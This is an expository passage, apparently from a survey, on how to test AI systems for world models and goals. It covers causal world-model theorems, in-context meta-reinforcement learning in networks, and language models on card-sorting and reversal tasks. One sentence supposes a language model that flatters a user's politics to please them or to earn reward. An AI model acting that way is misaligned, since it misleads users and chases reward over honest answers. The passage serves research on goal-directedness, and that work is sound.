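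Robustness is the range of changes in the environment that the system adapts to, and retargetability is the range of goals it can take on. The improved thermostat would not be very robust. A system would be robust but hard to retarget if it relearned the buttons after every swap but still headed for the right-hand end when the goal moved to the left.

### From adaptation to a world model

A crude rule can produce one successful switch, but it is much less likely to produce good behaviour across a wide range of changes. Richens and Everitt (2024) formalised this intuition as a theorem in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. If an agent has low regret under a large enough set of changes to its environment, its policy contains enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of which variables influence which, and with what probabilities. The model is exact when regret is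 zero, and its error grows in proportion to regret when regret is small.

A guessing game shows how the proof works. A player guesses whether the cheese is on the left or the right and wins 1 for a correct guess. The player knows q, the probability that the cheese is on the right, but the tester doesn't. The tester announces that, with probability r, she will move the cheese to the left before the player's guess counts. A good player says "right" as long as

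(1 − r)q > 0.5.

The tester gradually raises r. If the player switches to "left" at r = 0.444, then q must be 0.5/0.556, or 0.9. The tester has worked out where the cheese tends to be without looking at it. If the player is imperfect, with a regret of up to 0.05, the tester can still conclude that q lies between about 0.855 and 0.945.

A single test would have told the tester much less. If the player says "right" at r = 0 and "left" at r = 0.6, she learns only that q is at least one half. For the same reason, one successful adaptation to a button swap is weak evidence of a world model. The evidence is stronger when the system changes its behaviour at the right point across many different tests.

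The full proof extends this to everything that affects the outcome. The forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition that, to control an outcome despite disturbances, an agent needs to know how the outcome's immediate causes affect it, then how their own causes affect them, and so on.

The theorem has demanding assumptions. The agent must cope with every mixture of a broad class of interventions, which set a variable to a fixed value or systematically relabel its values. The agent's best decision must depend on the environment, and whoever reconstructs the model must know the agent's utility function, which gives the value of each outcome. The theorem also excludes a few finely tuned environments in which some variable has no effect on the agent's expected success.

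Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent knows what has changed. They argue that this doesn't weaken the conclusion, because an agent that has to discover the change itself faces a harder task and needs at least as much knowledge. Their assumption that the agent's decision can't affect the environment is a more serious restriction here, because it excludes both the mouse and the corridor. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) removed this restriction in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*.

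Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, varied the agent's goals instead. They assume an environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and fixed transition probabilities. The agent sees the state, receives a goal as an input and chooses its actions without randomness. For every goal made up of at most n steps, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its policy then determines each transition probability P to within

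√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

In the corridor, button A moves the agent from square 3 to square 4 with probability P = 0.9. If finishing a run counts as returning to the middle, the corridor satisfies the assumptions about the environment. For an agent with n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.045. With n = 11, it could be as large as 0.14.

The proof again relies on bets. The agent must bet either that at most r of its next ten presses of A in square 3 will lead to square 4 or that more than r will, and then make the presses. The chance of at most eight successes is 0.26 and the chance of at most nine is 0.65, so a good agent switches its bet between r = 8 and r = 9. An agent that had mastered the corridor with swapped buttons, where P = 0.1, would switch between r = 0 and r = 1. Longer sequences of presses give a more precise estimate of P.

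The researchers tried a version of this on agents trained in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average and became more accurate as the agents mastered longer goals. The researchers also proved that if an agent's goals concern only the next state, its policy contains no information about the transition probabilities, so such an agent doesn't need a world model.

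Later work relaxed the assumptions about the agent. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of their surroundings. Its running example is also a five-square corridor, in which moves can fail. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) required low regret only on average across tasks. Nayebi also points out that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must represent distinctions its goals never test. If a system has only had to cope with swapped buttons, its success doesn't show that it knows what happens at the walls.

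*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) notes that the 2025 result concerns many goals in a fixed environment, while the 2024 result concerns changes to the environment itself. The 2024 result is closer to the test discussed here. Richens and colleagues add that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. They also stress that they proved only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

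### Why a goal needs more evidence

Neither theorem shows that a system has a goal, because both take a goal as given. Richens and colleagues compare three kinds of inference. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a world model. Their own method infers a world model from a policy and a goal, so citing their theorem as proof of a goal would be circular.

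A world model also doesn't indicate any particular goal. Richens and Everitt proved that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies for any objective defined over the same variables. A system that understands the corridor perfectly could use that knowledge to reach the right end, reach the left end, or just answer questions about corridors.

It is also too easy to find some goal that fits a system's behaviour. Richens and colleagues note that, given a suitable world model, one may be able to describe even a system that acts purely at random as maximising some utility function. Inverse reinforcement learning can fully determine a reward only by observing the best policy in several environments.

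MacDermott and colleagues suggest identifying a goal by the set of interventions that a system adapts to. (Maximum entropy goal-directedness, a later measure, instead scores how well a proposed goal predicts behaviour.) They give the example of a language model that adjusts its answers to the user's politics, which might aim to please the user or to get more reward. These two goals would lead to different behaviour if flattery stopped earning reward and the model had a chance to learn this. In general, when a system passes both a button swap and a devaluation test, the evidence that it has a particular goal is stronger if it also stops adapting when its actions no longer affect the outcome.

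### The limits of prediction

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) showed in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that a tester may be unable to predict what a system will do after its environment changes. This holds even if the tester knows the system's goal and knows that the system correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in its usual environment.

In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and blood pressure also affects the patient's recovery. There are five equally common types of patient, and only two of them have blood pressure at a certain level. Doctors now want to use the AI on patients taking a second drug, which brings everyone to that level. The existing data don't show how the other three types would respond. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that fit the data equally well:

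| World model | Recovery with treatment 0 | Recovery with treatment 1 | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 80% | Treatment 1 |
| Second | 80% | 40% | Treatment 0 |

An AI with either model would have behaved the same way until the second drug arrived. Across the models that fit the data, the advantage of treatment 1 ranges from −0.4 to 0.8, so the tester can't rule out either choice.

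When a change to the environment sets a variable to a known value, Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition under which the tester can rule out a decision. Observing the system in several environments narrows the range of possible decisions further. But if the system learns only that some variable now behaves differently, not how, earlier data can't rule out any decision, however much there is.

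Predictions become weaker if the system's own goal only resembles the measured one. In the medical example, suppose that when the patient's test results indicate recovery, the AI's internal criterion agrees at least 90% of the time. The lower limit on the advantage of treatment 1 then falls from −0.4 to −0.64. With no assumption about how the two goals are related, it falls to −1 and the tester can predict nothing.

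These results give testers a reason to change the rules, since watching a system in its normal environment may not reveal how it would respond to a change. They also make early failures harder to interpret. When button A starts moving the system left, the system might infer that someone has swapped the buttons, or that the corridor now slopes so that both buttons mostly lead left. If it infers the second, it has no reason to switch to B, even if its goal is to reach the right end. A few presses of B would show which inference is correct, so the tester should give the system enough time and reason to try B before treating its persistence with A as evidence that it has no goal.

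## Networks trained to learn within their context

A frozen network will try button B and learn from the result only if its training produced weights that make it do so. Meta-RL produces such weights by training one network on so many different tasks that no fixed routine works in all of them. The studies below measure how well these networks adapt, but none was designed to detect a goal.

### Two loops

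Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, described an early version, in which one reinforcement learning algorithm slowly trains a network to act as a second, much faster one. Applied to the corridor, training would go as follows:

1. The training program picks a corridor at random and clears the network's memory. A leads right in half of the corridors and B in the other half.
2. The network completes ten runs in that corridor. Its weights stay fixed, but its memory carries over from each run to the next.
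3. The program adds up the reward from all ten runs and adjusts the weights slightly to make high totals more likely.
4. The program picks another corridor and starts again.

The network learns about one corridor over the ten runs, which make up the inner loop. The weight adjustments are the outer loop, through which it learns how to learn about corridors. These adjustments stop when training ends, but the network can still learn about a corridor through the inner loop.

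At each step, the network receives the current state, its previous action, the reward that followed and a signal that shows whether the run has ended. It combines these inputs with its memory, a list of numbers called the hidden state:

h<sub>t</sub> = f<sub>θ</sub>(h<sub>t−1</sub>, s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t−1</sub>, r<sub>t−1</sub>, d<sub>t−1</sub>),

where h is the hidden state, d is the end-of-run signal and θ stands for the weights. The network then chooses its next action based on h<sub>t</sub>. In a corridor where B leads right, a well-trained network might do this:

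| Square | Previous button | Reward | Run ended? | Next button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | 0 | No | A |
| 2 | A | 0 | No | B |
| 3 | B | 0 | No | B |
| 4 | B | 0 | No | B |
| 5 | B | 1 | Yes | B, in the next run |

The network needs its previous action as an input because the squares show that it moved left, but not which button moved it. It switches after one leftward move because A led left in half of its training corridors. If A had led left in only one training corridor in a thousand, waiting for the fourth leftward move would have been reasonable.

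Adding up the reward over all ten runs also encourages exploration, without anyone having to program it separately. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, explains that a network can only maximise this total by exploring the current task quickly and using what it finds in later runs.

Duan and colleagues tested their method in random environments, each with ten states, five actions and its own transition probabilities. Each run lasted ten steps. Over ten runs, the network collected an average total reward of 156, compared with 150 for the best hand-designed algorithm and 100 for random choice. Over 100 runs, it collected 1,914, compared with 1,974 for the best hand-designed algorithm. The researchers think the network did better over ten runs because that is too few to learn the dynamics properly, and it had learned to stop exploring and settle for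 a good action sooner. After a change of rules, such a network might stop exploring early for the same reason, and an experimenter could mistake this for indifference to the outcome.

### Four training signals

In RL², reward drives the weight changes during training and is also an input that the network still receives after training ends. If the goal had been at the right end of every training corridor, the network could ignore this input and head right. If the goal's position had varied between corridors, the network would have to use the reward input to find it. An experimenter could distinguish the two cases by setting the reward input to zero after training and checking whether the network still goes to the right end.

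Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a network to predict actions rather than to earn rewards. They ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many tasks and recorded everything it did, from its poor first attempts to its good later ones. They then trained a transformer, a type of network that can look back over its context and weight each part differently, to predict the next action in these records. The actions get better over the course of each record, so to predict them well, the transformer has to learn how the algorithm would improve on what it has done so far.

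In one test, the transformer had to find an invisible goal in a room of 81 squares. It observed its own position and received a reward whenever it reached the goal. It improved from one episode to the next with its weights frozen. Another transformer was trained only on records of expert play, which didn't show how a learner reaches that level. It mostly failed to learn in tests like this. When Laskin and colleagues filled the context with mediocre play, the expert-trained transformer continued at about that level, while the first transformer improved until its play was close to optimal.

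The transformer has copied the way the original algorithm responds to rewards. If goal-directedness depends on how behaviour responds to the effects of actions, the fact that the transformer learned this response by imitation shouldn't be a reason to attribute the goal only to the original algorithm. The result shows that training a network purely to predict actions can produce behaviour that looks like the pursuit of reward.

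In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained what they called a decision-pretrained transformer to predict the best action directly. Each training example contained some past steps from a task, a current state and the best action in that state. Whoever supplies the best action has to know the goal or get it from another trained system, so the goal shapes the training data even if nobody states it to the network.

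One of their experiments closely resembles the button swap. The goal was always in the same corner of a 10 × 10 room, but the effects of the five actions (four directions and "stay") differed between tasks, so "up" might move the network left. The researchers tested the network on 20 arrangements that were not in its training data. Given 100 recorded steps, it chose the best policy every time. When it had to gather its own experience, it worked out the new arrangement and became nearly optimal within one episode.

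The goal stayed in the same place throughout this experiment, so the weights could store its location and the network needed the context only to learn what the actions did. In the standard version of the task, the actions kept their effects and the goal moved, so the network had to infer the goal's location from rewards in its context. The same training signal can therefore lead a network to store the goal in its weights or to infer it from context, depending on what varies during training.

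In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) used reinforcement learning to train an agent called AdA in a simulated 3D world with more than 10<sup>40</sup> possible tasks. Each task can have its own rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when they come close together. Some or all of these rules can be hidden from AdA. At each step, AdA receives its goal as an input, along with a camera image, any visible rules, and its previous action and reward.

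AdA usually gets several trials at a task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets between trials but AdA's memory doesn't, so it can learn from a mistake it couldn't undo, such as destroying an object it needed. On new tasks, it explored, found a solution and then improved it, about as quickly as trained human players.

Of the four methods, AdA's makes it easiest to separate the goal from the dynamics, because an experimenter can change either the hidden rules or the stated goal while keeping the other fixed. But because AdA pursues whatever goal it receives, its success is little evidence of what it would do without one.

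### Learning rules inside frozen weights

These experiments show that frozen networks can learn, but not how. They may run a known learning algorithm internally. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) proved that, with suitable weights, a transformer can carry out several standard reinforcement learning algorithms, and that supervised training can find such weights given enough data.

Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, worked out exact weights for an algorithm called SARSA. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the future reward to expect after taking action a in state s. Following each step, it makes the update

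Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where r is the reward, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, α sets the size of the update and γ makes later rewards count for less. The expression in brackets is the difference between how good the step turned out to be and how good the system expected it to be.

Suppose a SARSA learner has mastered the original corridor with γ = 0.9. In square 3, its estimates are about 0.86 for A and 0.70 for B. After the swap, it presses A in square 3, lands in square 2, and presses A again, which has an estimate of 0.76 there. With α = 0.2, the estimate for A in square 3 drops only to about 0.82, so the learner still prefers A there. Its behavior will not change for a while, even though each setback reduces that preference.

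Liang and Lai's transformer makes such updates for 20 steps at once. Its input contains a record of each step, followed by the current estimates. Attention, the operation transformers use to combine information from their context, compares the estimates with each record. The weights make each comparison produce exactly the number in the brackets. The transformer multiplies that number by a description of the state and action, averages the results over the 20 steps and adds a fraction of this average to the estimates.

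They then trained a transformer to imitate SARSA's updates in 5,000 random environments, and its learned weights matched the predicted ones, apart from a scaling factor. Each environment had nine states, and an action could lead from any state to any other, with random probabilities.

The final test was a 3 × 3 grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners and a cliff in the middle. Falling off the cliff cost 1 point and sent the learner back to the start, and reaching the goal earned 1 point. With probability 0.1, a random action replaced the chosen one. The transformer had never met a grid, and it started with all its estimates at zero. It made 100 updates, using 2,000 steps of experience. Liang and Lai then fixed the estimates and measured the average number of steps to the goal over 32 runs:

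| Method | Steps to the goal |
|---|---|
| Frozen transformer | 4.56 |
| SARSA itself | 4.56 |
| Best possible policy | 4.50 |
| Random actions | 52.84 |

This is strong evidence that frozen weights can hold a general learning rule instead of a collection of solutions. But the transformer was trained to reproduce SARSA's updates, so it didn't discover the rule on its own. It also relied on ordinary code to turn its estimates into actions and feed the results back to it.

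The type of attention mattered too. Liang and Lai used a simplified, linear form. With the standard form, softmax attention, the average return in new random environments was at most 0.14, compared with 0.40 for SARSA. They explain that softmax attention can't represent the update exactly. In *Beyond Linear Attention*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed that softmax attention can carry out a related algorithm, with each layer of the transformer performing one round of updates. They also proved that the required weights minimise a training objective that doesn't involve copying a learning rule. However, their algorithm only estimates how good a fixed policy is, without improving it.

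SARSA has no built-in preference for reaching the corner of the grid. It raises its value estimates for actions that lead to reward, so if the experimenter had rewarded the transformer for falling off the cliff, the same weights should have led it to do that. In this case, the weights contain a way of learning, and the rewards determine the goal.

### A method that matches neither textbook type

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a small transformer to predict the best action, as Lee and colleagues had done, and then examined what it had learned. In their first set of tasks, the transformer had to find a reward in a 5 × 5 grid. Each square was identified by a list of ten random numbers rather than by coordinates, and the lists changed from task to task, so the transformer had to work out how the squares fitted together from a record of another agent's exploration.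 Because it was given this record, the experiment tested how well it used evidence but not whether it would gather any.

It performed close to the maximum once the record included a single visit to the reward. Q-learning, a standard model-free algorithm similar to SARSA, did worse with the same record, even after going through it many times.

The researchers also gave the transformer a record of a roundabout route to the reward. In over 60% of simulations it took the shortest route instead, often through squares that weren't in the record. Random choices would have produced this route 2% of the time. The simulations used only two layouts of start, goal and recorded route, with 100 sets of random numbers for each, so it's unclear how widely the result applies.

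Fang and Rajan concluded that the transformer found shortcuts through unfamiliar squares by arranging its records into a map, calculating the direction of the reward and choosing the action that pointed that way. It didn't seem to work like a model-based planner, which would have to look up the steps between its current position and the goal, because it still chose well when the researchers blocked its access to records of those steps. It didn't seem to use stored values like a model-free learner either. The researchers could extract something like a value for each square, but it tracked the straight-line distance to the goal more closely than the reward that the available moves could earn.

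This method might fail the button swap. Movement worked the same way in every grid, so the weights could store the direction in which each action moves the transformer. If "up" began to move it down, the transformer could have a correct map and the correct direction to move, but it would still choose the wrong action. Its training never required it to check what its actions did. By contrast, Lee and colleagues' network had to work out the effects of its actions in every task with rearranged actions.

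In Fang and Rajan's second set of tasks, which used branching mazes, the dynamics did vary. The training mazes had some branches missing, and the test maze was complete, with 127 states. The transformer again learned after a few rewards. It had learned to move back towards the entrance by default and to mark the records that lay on the path from the entrance to the reward. In the test maze, going back is the best move in all but a few states. A network that always went back would choose correctly about 94% of the time but almost never reach the reward. Experimenters should therefore measure both how often a system picks the right action and whether it reaches the goal.

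### Familiar and unfamiliar changes

All of these networks trained on varied tasks, so a new task may differ only slightly from the old ones, which makes success harder to interpret. For example, a network trained only on the original corridor and the fully swapped one could learn two routines, "keep pressing A" and "keep pressing B", and a rule for choosing between them after the first few moves. It would then pass the button swap without being able to work out a new route.

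To check for this, an experimenter could swap the buttons in some squares but not others. The network chooses a button in four squares, and the buttons in each can be swapped or not, so there are 16 possible corridors. The network has trained on only two of them. If the buttons are swapped only in squares 1 and 2, it should press B in those squares and A in squares 3 and 4. Neither routine does this, but a network that learns what the buttons do in each square could. Success in the other 14 corridors would be much better evidence that the network's behaviour depends on where its actions lead.

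Lee and colleagues' guarantee has a similar limit. They proved an upper bound on their network's expected regret that is proportional to C, the largest factor by which any task is more common in testing than in training. If a test includes a task that could not have appeared in training, C is infinite and the guarantee no longer applies, though the network may still succeed.

The studies differ in how far their test tasks departed from the training tasks. Lee and colleagues' new arrangements assigned the same five effects to different actions. AdA's test tasks had new rules generated by the same system as its training rules. Fang and Rajan's complete maze closely resembled the training mazes. Liang and Lai's grid was the most unfamiliar, because the random transition probabilities used in training would almost never produce anything like it.

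Laskin and colleagues tested whether networks could adapt when the rewards changed. Each network chose between ten slot-machine levers. During training, the odd-numbered levers were better 95% of the time, and in the test the even-numbered levers were. The network trained to imitate a learning algorithm did nearly as well as that algorithm. A network trained with RL² did well when the odd levers were better but couldn't adapt to the change.

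This is the opposite of what one might expect if training for reward made a network pursue reward more robustly. A likely explanation is that RL² trained its network to rely on the odd levers, because doing so usually led to reward. The algorithm that the other network copied starts by treating all levers alike. So how well a system adapts is a poor guide to whether its training used reward.

### Changes during a task

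In all the experiments described so far, the dynamics stayed the same while the network was learning about a task. Some experiments varied the dynamics between tasks, and others didn't vary them at all.

| Experiment | Differences between tasks | Did the dynamics vary? |
|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues, random environments | Transitions and rewards | Yes |
| Laskin and colleagues | Location or probability of rewards | No |
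| Lee and colleagues, standard room | Location of the goal | No |
| Lee and colleagues, rearranged actions | Effects of actions | Yes |
| Adaptive Agents Team | Goals, worlds and rules about objects | Yes |
| Fang and Rajan, grids | Appearance of squares and location of reward | No |
| Fang and Rajan, mazes | Branches, appearance and location of reward | Yes |
| Liang and Lai | Transitions and rewards | Yes |

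None of these networks had to overcome a habit based on its own context, which Run and Ding regard as the central case. Their training may even have made such a habit harder to overcome. If the rules never change during a task, old records are as useful as new ones, and a network does best to weight them equally. After twenty successful runs in the corridor, the context contains about 40 more rightward than leftward moves after pressing A. If the experimenter then swapped the buttons, the network would have to press A about 50 more times before the leftward moves caught up. If its training had included sudden swaps, it could have learned to rely on recent records and switch much sooner.

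Some networks may also have trouble distinguishing recent records from old ones. Lee and colleagues gave their transformer no explicit information about the order of its records, and Fang and Rajan used the same design. This makes sense if the rules are fixed, but after a swap the context would contain contradictory records of what A does, with no clear sign of which ones still apply.

Chen, Ito and Imaizumi (2025), in *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, studied changes that occur while a network is learning. They measured dynamic regret, which compares the network's total reward with the best achievable total when the best choice keeps changing. They proved that a suitably trained transformer can keep this regret to roughly

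min{√(JT), Δ<sup>1/3</sup>T<sup>2/3</sup> + √T},

where T is the number of rounds, J is one more than the number of changes and Δ is the total size of the changes. (The full result has further terms for imperfect training and approximation.) With 10,000 rounds and three changes, √(JT) is 200, or about 0.02 per round, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A standard algorithm that assumes a fixed environment can have regret that grows in proportion to T. The transformer avoids this by discarding outdated information and, in effect, starting again. In experiments, transformers matched or outperformed algorithms designed for changing environments.

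However, Chen and colleagues' measure of change covers only rewards, and the button swap changes transitions, so their result doesn't guarantee that a transformer would cope with the swap. People in the revaluation experiments coped better with new rewards than with new transitions.

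## Language models in short tasks with hidden rule changes

Language models learn mostly from text and have not been trained on corridors with swapped buttons, but they can still adapt in context. Researchers have tested this with short tasks that psychologists designed for people. In each round, the model reads a record of earlier rounds, gives an answer and receives feedback. At some point, the rule for which answers succeed changes without any signal. Run and Ding regard this kind of change as the central case.

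### Early tests with fixed rules

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, the first of these studies to attract wide attention, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a version of the two-step task in which the transition probabilities stayed fixed. The task separates planners from model-free learners by how they react to rare transitions. The model chose a spaceship to planet X or planet Y, reached the chosen planet 70% of the time, and traded with an alien for treasure or junk. GPT-3 behaved as a planner would. Over 200 runs of 20 rounds, it became less likely to repeat its choice of spaceship after a rare transition led to treasure, and more likely to after one led to junk.

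*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test on 35 models. Larger models behaved more like planners, and GPT-4 did so more than people did. Prompting five models to step back and identify the relevant principles more than doubled the measure of planner-like behavior on average.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the spaceships' probabilities stayed fixed. A model can also easily look like a planner in this version without learning the transitions, because each spaceship is named after the planet it usually reaches. The model can fly to a planet that gave treasure and avoid one that gave junk.

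*CogBench* included one task with changing rewards. One slot machine paid about $60 per pull and another about $40, and their payouts swapped every 18 to 22 trials. The prompt described this schedule but didn't announce the switches. Most well-known models struggled, but GPT-4 and Claude 1 did not. Later studies concentrated on changes like this.

### Card sorting

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which dates from the 1940s, the player matches each new card to one of four others by colour, shape or number. Nobody tells the player which attribute counts. The player only learns whether each match was correct, and the rule changes after a while.

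Three recent studies gave language models text versions of this test: *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025), and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026).

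| Study | Models | Rounds | When the rule changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 | 64 | After 8 correct matches in a row |
| de Langis and colleagues | Two sizes each of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 | 102 | After 10 to 15 rounds, regardless of success |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | Ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | Up to 64 or 96 | After 5 correct matches in a row |

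Four of the five models that Li and colleagues tested made more correct matches than their 120 human participants, and the fifth, DeepSeek-R1, did about as well. In the 2026 study by Haznitrama and colleagues, the best models matched or exceeded the human range when the task was presented as text. The study scored each rule by dividing five by the number of guesses a player needed, so two errors followed by five correct matches earned 5/7, or 0.71. Eleven people averaged 0.78, or 0.84 when they could look back at earlier rounds as the models could.

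By contrast, the models in de Langis and colleagues' study were right only 27% to 44% of the time. Random choice would give 25%, and people usually score 70% to 80%. The models did no better after a rule had been in force for several rounds, and their accuracy fell as the conversation went on.

One likely reason is that de Langis and colleagues didn't let the models reason before answering, because the original test asks people to respond quickly. Li and colleagues asked for a reason with every choice and included earlier reasons in the record. The models differed too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. But it suggests that a model allowed only immediate answers may fail for reasons that have little to do with its goals.

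### Why perseverative errors can be a good sign

Li and colleagues also found that all the models except DeepSeek-R1 made more perseverative errors than random ones, though the average difference for GPT-4o was close to zero. People made more random errors. A perfect player would show the same pattern as the models, so the pattern does not by itself show that the models were more rigid than people.

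A perfect player can't know that the rule has changed until the old one fails, so it makes one perseverative error per change. It then has two rules left to try and picks the wrong one half of the time, which adds an average of half a random error per change. If each choice fits only one rule, the player would face about six changes in 64 rounds. It would make about six perseverative errors and four others, of which about three would follow rule changes and an average of one would come while it looks for the first rule.

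A system that adapts almost perfectly should be expected to make more perseverative errors than random ones. People made more random errors because they slipped more often, not because they were better at abandoning old rules. Li and colleagues also fitted a learning model to the choices, which indicated that the language models generally reacted more strongly to negative feedback than people did. Some of the language models may still have kept following old rules a little too long, because the balance between the two kinds of error can't rule that out.

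Haznitrama and colleagues used a better measure, which counts how often a player returns to a rule that feedback has ruled out since the last change. It leaves out the unavoidable first error after a change. When they applied it to the weaker models in a version with pictures of the cards, they found that most errors came after a model had found the right rule and then either drifted away from it or went back to a rule that had failed. Automatic notes restating the model's current guess and the feedback seemed to help in the harder picture version, though the effect narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). If the effect is real, part of the models' difficulty was keeping track of the rule.

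Image input doesn't always hurt performance. *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (2025) reports that models that can process images sorted cards at a human level.

### Reversals with invented words

A system can respond to a change of rules by revising all its answers at once or by relearning them one at a time. In the corridor, it might work out from one square that someone has swapped the buttons, or discover separately in each square that B now leads right.

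In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) tested language models with invented words such as "baf" and "teq". Each session used four words, and the correct response to each was either "left" or "right". A correct response earned $25 or $5, and a wrong one earned nothing. Sessions lasted up to 320 trials, and every 15 to 32 trials all four correct responses reversed without notice. Once a system that understood this structure had seen one word's correct response reverse, it could reverse its responses to the other three without first seeing them under the new rules.

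The researchers tested 11 open-weight models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in 30 sessions each. They counted a session as showing inference if the model's first such guess after each switch was right significantly more often than chance. In a session with twelve switches, that means at least ten correct guesses. Only 16.2% of sessions met this standard, and larger models met it more often. Across all sessions, the first guess was right 45% of the time, so the models leaned slightly towards the old rules.

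A group of proprietary models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, generally did better, and people did better still. However, the study excluded 17 of its 58 human participants for scoring below 80% overall, whereas models only had to do better than chance before the switches. In the sessions that showed inference, the models' accuracy jumped to about 80% on the second trial after a switch. This is less striking because the researchers had selected those sessions for their accuracy on these same guesses.

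Zeng and Wang also used a simple classifier to identify which set of rules was in force from the open-weight models' internal activity. They trained it on trials with two of the words and tested it on trials with the other two. It was right 85% of the time in sessions with inference and 75% in sessions without it. This difference was clearest in the later layers. The classifier's accuracy on new words suggests that the models represent the rules similarly for every word.

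The analysis included only trials with correct responses, and most of these probably came well after a switch. It doesn't reveal what the models represented when they made their first wrong guess, so it doesn't show that models in the other sessions knew the rules had changed and failed to use this knowledge.

To find out whether these representations contribute to inference, the researchers adjusted the models' weights in two ways:

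- **Predicting responses and outcomes.** Training on similar sessions with different words raised the share of sessions with inference from 16.2% to 76.1%.
- **Shaping the internal activity.** Training that only made the representations more consistent across conditions raised it to 43.2%.

The second result is good evidence that the representations help produce the inference. But the training used labels for the true set of rules, so it also gave the models information about the task's structure.

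After each trial, the researchers added the correct response and its reward to the open-weight model's prompt, whatever the model had answered. If the model answered "left" just after a switch, the next prompt showed that "right" had earned $25, not that "left" had earned nothing. The models were therefore predicting the choices of someone who was always right, and never had to recover from their own mistakes.

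### Centaur: predicting a switch without making one

A model can be good at predicting someone who adapts and still be bad at adapting. The clearest example is Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 that Marcel Binz and colleagues trained to predict people's choices in 160 psychological experiments. They proposed using it to simulate participants in new experiments. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) tested whether it could in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*.

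In the main task, one slot machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%. After trial 50, the machines swapped probabilities without notice, and the task continued for another 50 trials.

The researchers first tested how well Centaur could predict the choices of a simple learning program. The program keeps an estimate of each machine's value and moves it halfway towards each new result, with a win counting as 1 and a loss as 0. If its estimates are 0.8 and 0.2, two losses in a row on the better machine lower that machine's estimate to 0.2, and the program then chooses each machine equally often. Centaur predicted the program's choices better than Llama 3.1 70B, the ordinary model it was based on.

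Then they let each model play for itself, adding its choices and their results to the prompt. Over 32 runs, Centaur switched only weakly after trial 50, and the runs varied widely. In some runs it settled on the first machine early and never switched, while in others it chose each machine about half the time, apparently at random. Llama 3.1 70B was worse at prediction but reversed its choices more clearly.

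Suppose a person chooses the first machine 53 times and then the second machine 47 times. A rule that always predicts the person's previous choice will be right in 98 of 99 predictions. Its only mistake is at the switch, the one choice that shows the person adapting. If the same rule makes the choices instead of predicting them, it repeats its first choice 100 times. Namazova and colleagues used a similar repetition rule for comparison, and it predicted reasonably well but didn't adapt when it made the choices.

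In a prediction test, the model can see from the record that the person has switched and only has to follow, but when it plays for itself, it has to start the switch. If it doesn't, its context fills with its own repeated choices, which may make further repetition more likely. Binz and Schulz had already noticed that GPT-3 favoured options that appeared more often in its prompt. They suggested that this came partly from its training on text, where a recent phrase is likely to appear again.

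Centaur switched only weakly even though its training data included a reversal task with slot machines, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the result. It also did poorly at card sorting, which was not in that data. On that task, it made many more perseverative errors than people and more often abandoned a rule that was working.

A model trained on prediction can still adapt. Laskin and colleagues trained a transformer only to predict actions, and it improved when it chose its own. But a tester can't infer adaptation from good predictions. If predictions are the only data available, the tester should at least score the few trials after each change separately, since an average over all trials can hide a failure to anticipate the switch.

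### What these tasks can show

The card-sorting results are evidence of in-context adaptation, because the best models changed their answers after one or two failures, despite a run of successes with the old rule. However, the rule changed after only five correct matches in one study and eight in the other, so the models had little time to form a habit.

Inferring a goal from these results is harder because the feedback usually shows whether an answer succeeded. In card sorting, the system reads "correct" or "failed", whereas in the corridor it learns only which square it is in and has to relate this to its goal. Namazova and colleagues used the words "REPEAT" and "SWITCH", which are practically instructions. In the version by Li and colleagues, the best strategy is to keep an attribute after success and change it after failure, much like the crude rule "change buttons after two setbacks".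 They came close to stating this strategy in their instructions by warning that the rule would change and that errors meant it was time to adjust.

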